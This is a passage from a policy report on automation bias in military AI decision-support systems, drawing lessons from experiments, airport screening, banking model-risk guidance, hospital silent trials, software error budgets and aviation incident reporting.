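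| Missed faults | Wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | 20% | 5% |

The second row suggests that people learn quickly from a failure. After one missed fault in the test, students who had previously received only a warning did almost as well as the others. The third row shows that the lesson is narrow. Experiencing missed faults made students watch the system more closely when no alarm was sounding, but it did not make them more likely to reject a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the reverse result, in which experiencing wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch for missed faults. They conclude that training should include failures of every function a system performs.

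Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that warnings fade because each correct result makes checking the aid seem like wasted effort. People check a little less, nothing bad happens, and so they check less again. A warning given at the start loses its effect as good results accumulate, while a failure interrupts the run. In their experiment, people's trust recovered from one failure after about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking habits lasted. They still examined 97 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 92 percent among people who had not yet seen the aid fail, and did not take measurably longer to do so.

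But checking is not always enough. Eleven people in that experiment accepted the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of the five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the display had shown a much lower one. An instructor who looked only at a log of their clicks would have concluded that they had checked properly.

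Both experiments were small and lasted hours, while a Patriot crew may watch a nearly faultless system for months. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review from the same period, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The Berlin results fit this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some people made errors even after experiencing failures.

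People also have to find out when the machine has failed. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss hard physics, probability and logic questions with a language model that was either always right or always wrong. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, the reliable model went on to persuade them 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the unreliable model persuaded them 48 percent of the time, no less often than the reliable one (38 percent).

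People in an earlier test averaged 47 percent on the questions, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so people could not have found the model's errors on their own. Analysts who rarely learn whether their judgments were right are in a similar position, so exercises with known answers may be their best chance to learn how reliable a system is.

Showing trainees a machine's failures could also make them too suspicious. In the Berlin simulation, a full check gave participants enough information to tell whether a diagnosis was right, so extra checking carried little risk. Intelligence is often ambiguous, and a suspicious analyst may reject good advice without being able to show it is wrong. In the forecasting experiments on algorithm aversion, people who had seen a model err often abandoned it even though it was more accurate than they were. Instructors can reduce this risk by including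 cases where the machine is right and the trainee's first answer is wrong, and by telling trainees how often the system fails in normal use.

### Planting errors in live work

The effect of classroom exposure may wear off, so some organisations continue the exposure on the job. Airport screeners look at X-rays of luggage all day and almost never see a bomb. Threat image projection, a system used at many airports, inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds or lets the bag pass, the software reveals that the image was a test.

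Rarity alone makes people more likely to miss a target. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people who searched cluttered images for tools missed 7 percent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Later work by the same group found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced the misses for a while. Much of the improvement came from people becoming more willing to report a target, which also produces more false alarms. These laboratory results support the idea behind planted images but don't directly measure its effect at airports.

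Planted cases also let a headquarters estimate what share of wrong targets its reviewers catch. Suppose it reviews 1,000 proposed targets a month and two of them are wrong. If it adds 20 planted errors, reviewers will see an error about once in every 46 targets instead of once in 500. If they catch 16 of the 20, their catch rate is 80 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 56 and 94 percent. After ten months with the same number of planted errors and the same catch rate, that range would narrow to between 74 and 85 percent.

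That figure would apply only to the kinds of error the headquarters had planted. Reviewers who learned to spot a misplaced coordinate might still miss an outdated label on a school. They might also recognise planted cases by some quirk in their appearance, which would inflate the results.

A test can cause disruption if people mistake it for a real threat. In April 2006, screeners at Atlanta's airport saw an image of a bomb that the software failed to mark as a test, and officials evacuated the security area for about two hours. Dismissing a real threat as a test could be worse. In targeting, a planted error that stayed in the system might lead to a strike on a real building. A headquarters would need a technical block to stop anyone approving a strike on a planted target, however the reviewers responded. An air defence crew with a minute to decide should probably see planted tracks only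 in a simulator.

### Challenging a decision as a team

A person who notices a mistake also has to make others listen. In December 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem. The other crew members knew that fuel was low but did not make clear how urgent the problem was. After this and similar accidents, NASA and the airlines developed crew resource management, which trains captains to invite objections and junior crew members to keep raising a concern until someone deals with it.

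Armed forces adopted the method for their own aircrews, and hospitals borrowed it from aviation. The US Defense Department then helped develop TeamSTEPPS, a version for medical teams that a civilian health agency now promotes. One of its rules is that anyone whose safety concern goes unanswered should raise it at least twice. Ideas about organisations have also moved from military to civilian use. CSET notes that health researchers have extensively studied "high reliability organizations", a term that came from research on aircraft carriers.

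The benefits of team training are less certain than its reputation suggests. In a 2010 study of American veterans' hospitals, Neily and colleagues found that deaths after surgery fell by 18 percent in hospitals that had trained their teams and by 7 percent in those still waiting for training. But the hospitals were not randomly assigned, and the programme also introduced briefings and checklists. In a French trial that did assign hospitals at random (Duclos and colleagues, 2016), major complications fell by roughly a third where surgical teams received the training, but by almost as much where they did not. Most of that drop therefore cannot be credited to the training.

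These studies concern people challenging other people. When a second person challenges a machine's advice, the challenge is most useful if that person has looked at separate evidence, because two officers reading the same screen can make the same mistake. In an exercise, an instructor could give one officer the software's recommendation and another officer the original images, then see whether the second officer can change the first one's mind.

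People also need enough skill to know when to object, which is a good reason to practise without the machine. The Berlin students spent about four hours learning to find faults by hand before they used the automated aid. In the larger experiment, only those who passed a test of this skill could continue. Seeing the aid fail might have helped much less with people who could not interpret the readings. Regular manual practice should help preserve that ability, although the evidence that people lose skills by working with AI is mixed.

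### What armed forces have tried

The longest record comes from the Patriot missile system. Hawley argues that crews should build trust gradually through experience and learn which situations need a closer look. He recommends practice with "tough cases" that stretch their understanding of the system, instead of the set drills that the Army's inquiry criticised after the 2003 accidents. He also wants crews to know in detail how the system's settings determine what it does. If his account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, a general course on AI would not have taught the officer involved what the order to ready the launchers would do.

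The Army accepted part of this advice, such as practice with incidents like those of 2003. But by January 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training, and most of the changes were additions to old courses. Hawley writes that the Army had not adopted the new approaches to crew training that researchers had recommended. Crews still struggled when tests departed from the script, perhaps because, as the Berlin experiments suggest, practising with one kind of failure may leave people no better prepared for another. Hawley gives no error rates, so it is unclear from his account how much the partial changes helped.

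West Point has gone further in general education about AI. All its cadets learn about human-machine teaming, and the academy made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. Kahn and colleagues suggest that such teaching may help explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but concede that they cannot prove this. Every cadet in the experiment attended West Point, so the study could not compare them with similar cadets who had not had the teaching.

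One result counts slightly against this explanation. Cadets scored much higher than civilians on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience (0.41 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1). But in the statistical model that compared the two groups, a higher score did not predict fewer errors, and it probably should have if knowledge of AI protected people. However, the index is crude, and West Point may teach habits of checking that the index does not measure. The academy could find out more by testing cadets when they arrive and again before they graduate, or by giving a new course to some classes a term before others.

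The Pentagon also trains people to use AI for ordinary office work. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform for commercial language models, to its military and civilian staff and offered them free training, which it described as a way to build confidence in using AI. More confidence helps someone who avoids a reliable tool, but it could harm someone who already accepts too many of its answers. To find out which effect was larger, the Pentagon could give staff a mixture of right and wrong answers before and after the course and count how many of each they accept.

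Training also has to keep up with the software. CSET describes how Boeing added a flight-control system to the 737 Max without explaining it well to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators found that pilots had not responded to the system as Boeing had assumed. Central Command faces a milder version of this problem with Maven, which received dozens of changes after the Minab strike. Analysts who trained on the old version need to learn what the new checks can find and what they can miss.

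Governments have promised to provide such training. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls on states to train personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems" (quoted in Kahn et al.). The training is meant to help them make sound judgments in context and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

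The clause does not define what counts as sufficient, and it relies on understanding, the method described here with the weakest evidence. A government could reasonably claim to meet it by giving every user a course like the one Qazi's physicians had taken. Civilian law has a similar gap. Vicente and Matute point out that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in high-impact areas, but that current legislation does not define what competencies the overseers need.

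## Which controls from banks, hospitals and software firms have armed forces adopted?

Even with well-designed displays and well-trained analysts, an organisation can still put faulty software into use or never find out that it is failing. Banks, hospitals, software firms and airlines have procedures for both problems. Armed forces have long used similar procedures for weapons and aircraft, but there is little public evidence that they apply them to decision-support systems.

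| Civilian control | Nearest military counterpart | Publicly known use for decision-support systems |
|---|---|---|
| Independent validation, model inventories and recorded overrides (banks) | Independent testing of weapons | Partial. A common US assessment framework is still to come |
| Silent trials and monitoring after release (hospitals) | Exercises and field tests | Exercises, but no known silent trial |
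| Error budgets and deliberate outages (software firms) | Failure limits for munitions, practice without GPS | None known |
| Incident reporting without blame (aviation) | Confidential reporting by aircrew | Proposed, but not known to exist |

### Checking models in banks

A bank can lose money if a model it relies on is wrong, or if staff use a model for the wrong purpose. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, told American banks to keep an inventory of their models, including those in development or recently retired, and to review each one at least once a year.

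*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) describes how banks should check their models. It was issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Before a model's first use, people who did not build it and have no stake in its approval examine its design and data and test its results. If they find serious faults, the bank should not use the model, or should restrict it tightly until the faults are fixed. Later, staff compare the model's estimates with what happened. They also record each override, when someone ignores, alters or reverses the model's output, and check whether it gave a better result. If staff override a model often, or their overrides usually improve on it, the bank probably needs to revise it.

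A log of overrides is useful, but it misses commission errors, in which a person follows a model's wrong advice. Overrides that corrected a model's error can also be hard to count, because a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a headquarters seldom learns whether a target it rejected was real.

The regulators wrote that people can challenge a model effectively only if they have the incentive, competence and influence to do so. They warned that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and the same is probably true of staff under pressure to produce targets. The analyst who noticed the school at Minab in 2019 had the competence, but the note had no influence on the target database.

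Independent reviewers can also approve a bad model. In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7, JPMorgan Chase's reviewers approved a new model of how much a trading desk might lose in a day, even though staff had to copy its data between spreadsheets by hand. One spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller. The desk later lost about $6 billion. The model helped to hide the danger, though it did not cause most of that loss.

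In April 2026, American regulators replaced SR 11-7 with looser guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

| Subject | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Use before validation | Possible if checks are not feasible, with other controls | Possible for reasons such as urgent business need, with other controls |
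| Overrides | Banks should record and analyse them | No passage on them |
| Inventory of models | Banks should keep one | Described as common industry practice |
| Generative AI and AI agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the new guidance, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. A military headquarters that copied these definitions would probably exempt both Patriot's programmed classification rules and the language models in Maven.

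In November the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for examining how banks use generative AI and AI agents. It calls these "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. OCC (2026) suggests matching controls to the harm a failure could do rather than to how sophisticated the software is. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents. By the same reasoning, the 1980s database behind the Minab strike deserved at least as much checking as Maven. The framework sets no enforceable requirements for banks, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

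The closest military equivalent to a bank's independent reviewers is the Pentagon's operational testing office, which Congress created in 1983 to judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to end its contractor support, arguing that it duplicated other work. The cut came while the Pentagon was trying to adopt AI faster, though no public evidence links the cut to a particular failure.

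Other parts of the bank procedure are less developed. In 2022 the GAO found that the Pentagon lacked a full plan for completing its inventory of AI projects. Congress has since required a standard framework for assessing AI models, but *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the framework as still to be developed. The Pentagon has not disclosed whether Maven's users record their overrides.

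### Silent trials in hospitals

In a silent trial, a hospital runs a model on current patients but hides its predictions from the staff treating them. Researchers then compare the predictions with what happened. Because the staff don't see the predictions, the model cannot harm patients or change the outcomes used to judge it.

Jethro Kwong and colleagues at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children described such a trial in 2022. Their model predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. Its AUC had been 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and the format of the images had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further groups of patients.

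Hospitals also need to keep checking a model after its release. In April 2020 the University of Michigan switched off Epic's sepsis alerts because the Covid-19 pandemic had changed its mix of patients and caused a surge of false alarms. But civilian practice is uneven, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's model before researchers at Michigan published an independent test of it.

Maven's performance dropped in a similar way while it was in use. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, reports that Maven's computer vision was at first trained only on images of the Middle East and Afghanistan. It was of little help when American staff tried to track refugee movements in Ukraine after Russia's 2022 invasion, so they had to add satellite images of Ukraine to its training data. A silent trial could have revealed the problem before anyone tried to rely on the system.

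A headquarters could have new software record its proposed targets for a month while analysts worked as before. Reviewers could examine every target on which the software and the analysts disagreed. They would still miss errors that both made, and they would not learn how staff respond to the software's mistakes, because the staff would never see them. The closest public counterpart to such a trial is the Air Force's planning trials, which scored human and machine plans separately but used exercise problems instead of real operations.

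### Error budgets and deliberate outages

Software firms accept that their services will sometimes fail, and decide in advance how much failure to allow, which is called an error budget. If a service should work 99.9 percent of the time, its error budget is about 43 of the 43,200 minutes in 30 days. A faulty update that takes the service down for half an hour leaves 13 minutes. At Google, which popularised the method, a team can keep releasing new features quickly until it has used up its budget, then stops and works on reliability instead.

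A service that almost never fails creates a different danger. Bellotti writes that many of Google's most costly outages happened because design teams had assumed certain internal services were perfect, so Google began causing errors in them on purpose. For example, when an internal service called Chubby had exceeded its reliability target for a quarter, engineers would briefly shut it down. Any software that could not cope without Chubby then failed at a time the engineers had chosen.

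Under an error budget for targeting, a headquarters might decide to tolerate one strike on a wrong target per month. Suppose its software proposes 1,000 targets a month, 20 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 16 of the errors. The other four lead to wrong strikes, which is four times the budget. To meet the budget, the headquarters could catch 19 of the 20 errors, use software that makes only five errors per 1,000 targets, or consider only 250 targets a month.

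An error budget set as a rate, rather than a fixed number, would allow more wrong strikes as the pace of the war increased. A rate of one per 1,000 would have allowed 13 over the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

One reason for an armed force to set such a number, even when an error can kill, is that every armed force already accepts some mistakes, usually without stating how many. A written limit would make commanders state what they accept and set a point at which they have to stop. American forces have set comparable numbers before. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for a strike they expected to kill more than about 30 civilians. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded.

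The main objection is that people treat a budget as something to spend. Google wants its teams to use what is left for riskier releases, but a commander with an unused allowance of wrong strikes should not relax the checks. Unlike a minute of downtime, each death is also a separate loss that no later success makes up for. The law of war requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify each target, so staying below a monthly total would not excuse a skipped check. Armed forces can also relax limits under pressure. In 2017, when the Pentagon still lacked enough munitions that met the 1 percent limit, it let commanders keep using older munitions.

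An error budget therefore makes more sense as a trigger for suspending software than as an allowance. Even then, counting wrong strikes would trigger suspension late. If each one took three months to confirm, the headquarters in the example would make about 12 more before confirming the first. It would get an earlier warning, without anyone being killed, by counting the planted errors that reviewers miss and the real errors they catch just before a strike. Suspension is also realistic only where staff can do the work without the software, which is less likely in air defence than in planning.

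Deliberate outages are easier to accept, and armed forces already train for the loss of some technology. In 2015, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS. A headquarters could switch off its targeting software for a day during an exercise and compare the results with and without it. It is unclear whether any headquarters does this with Maven.

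### Reporting mistakes without blame

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. They reported it, but United warned only its own pilots.

The accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send in accounts of mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA, which can punish pilots, does not run the system. It waives some penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

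Armed forces have adopted this approach for flying. US Air Force aircrew can report their own errors confidentially. After a serious accident, the service holds an investigation to prevent a repeat, and witnesses can speak to it in confidence. It holds a separate investigation to establish the facts for legal purposes.

CSET recommends similar records for decision-support systems. A responsible-AI officer in each unit would document software flaws and user mistakes and report them to a higher authority. CSET also proposes that operators involved in lethal operations pass examinations and that units regularly renew their certification. American practice appears to be some way behind these proposals, judging by the lack of common guidelines that CNN's sources described after the false report about a Chinese ship.

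The Pentagon's civilian-harm staff did part of this work for mistaken strikes until the Pentagon cut most of their posts. Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that special-operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed civilians less often. This is only a correlation, but it gives commanders a practical reason to study mistakes, in addition to the moral one.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to designate one accountable person for every engagement in which AI helped to choose the target. That person would have a reason to hide mistakes. Aviation addresses this problem by protecting reports of near misses but not of accidents. If the armed forces did the same, an analyst who almost passed on a false AI report could describe the error without penalty, while a strike that killed civilians would still lead to a full investigation.

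### What military policy covers

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action, is Directive 3000.09, last revised by the Pentagon in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

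Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, suggests targets or ranks options for a commander. In their view, officials have neglected such software because they assume it preserves human judgment as long as a person makes the final decision. The experiments on wrong advice give good reason to doubt that assumption.

The law of war binds a commander whatever software suggested the target, but it does not ensure that anyone tests the software. It is hard to decide where a rule wider than the directive should stop, since weather forecasts and maps also influence strikes. Even the directive's existing terms cause disputes. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the Pentagon should update its definitions. The OCC's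 approach of judging a system by the harm its failure could do would avoid some of these disputes, because software that suggests targets would rank high whether or not it counted as part of a weapon.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. With staffs as small as Maven allows, that would require many more reviewers or far fewer targets.

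The Pentagon has newer written procedures for some uses of AI. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports on guidance that took effect on 8 September. It covers how programmers produce software but doesn't cover how officers use AI recommendations.

Britain's policy, JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI across defence, including decision support. It requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and it requires project teams to assess ethical risks. The ministry has published little about how units apply the policy, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has delayed or changed any system.

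International commitments are weaker still. The countries that endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration agreed to test military AI throughout its life, train staff about automation bias, and keep the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. But the declaration is voluntary and provides for no inspections. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a further set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

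### Speed or certification first?

American defence officials argue that they cannot wait for slow approvals. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth called for adoption at "wartime speed". He wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and judged that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI.

Officials have made the same case for weapons that shoot down drones. In October a spokesperson said that the Pentagon's counter-drone task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the corrected guidance that followed in November as an attempt to reform lengthy approvals for buying and fielding these weapons. The argument is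 strong for counter-drone weapons because troops waiting for one may have no other defence. It is weaker for software that proposes fixed targets, because a headquarters without it can still plan strikes, only more slowly.

ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a "model card" that lists its training data and their gaps, the conditions in which testers have validated it, its known failures and unsuitable uses. ARI argues that developers settle most of these matters before a system reaches its users, and that a programme gains supporters who make it harder to restrict later. Staff could have learned from a card for the early version of Maven that nobody had validated it on images of Ukraine.

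Certification before purchase describes only the version tested. Maven has already changed a good deal since Minab, and if the Pentagon does adopt new models within a month of their release, a card could be out of date almost immediately. Suppliers would have to update it after every major change, which would reduce the speed Hegseth wants.

ARI also proposes a delay of at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon can use lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defensive systems. The proposal is based partly on research into how long drivers need to understand a traffic scene. Five seconds may be enough to notice an obvious mistake, but not to check a target. Even the 20-second reviews reported for Lavender were too short to do so. ARI accepts that a delay would not guarantee meaningful oversight.

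Bank regulators offer a compromise between speed and certification. Under the 2026 guidance, a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if the bank tells users about the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricting the model's use. A headquarters could do the same by letting new software propose targets only where staff have at least a day to check them, and running it on everything else without using its output.
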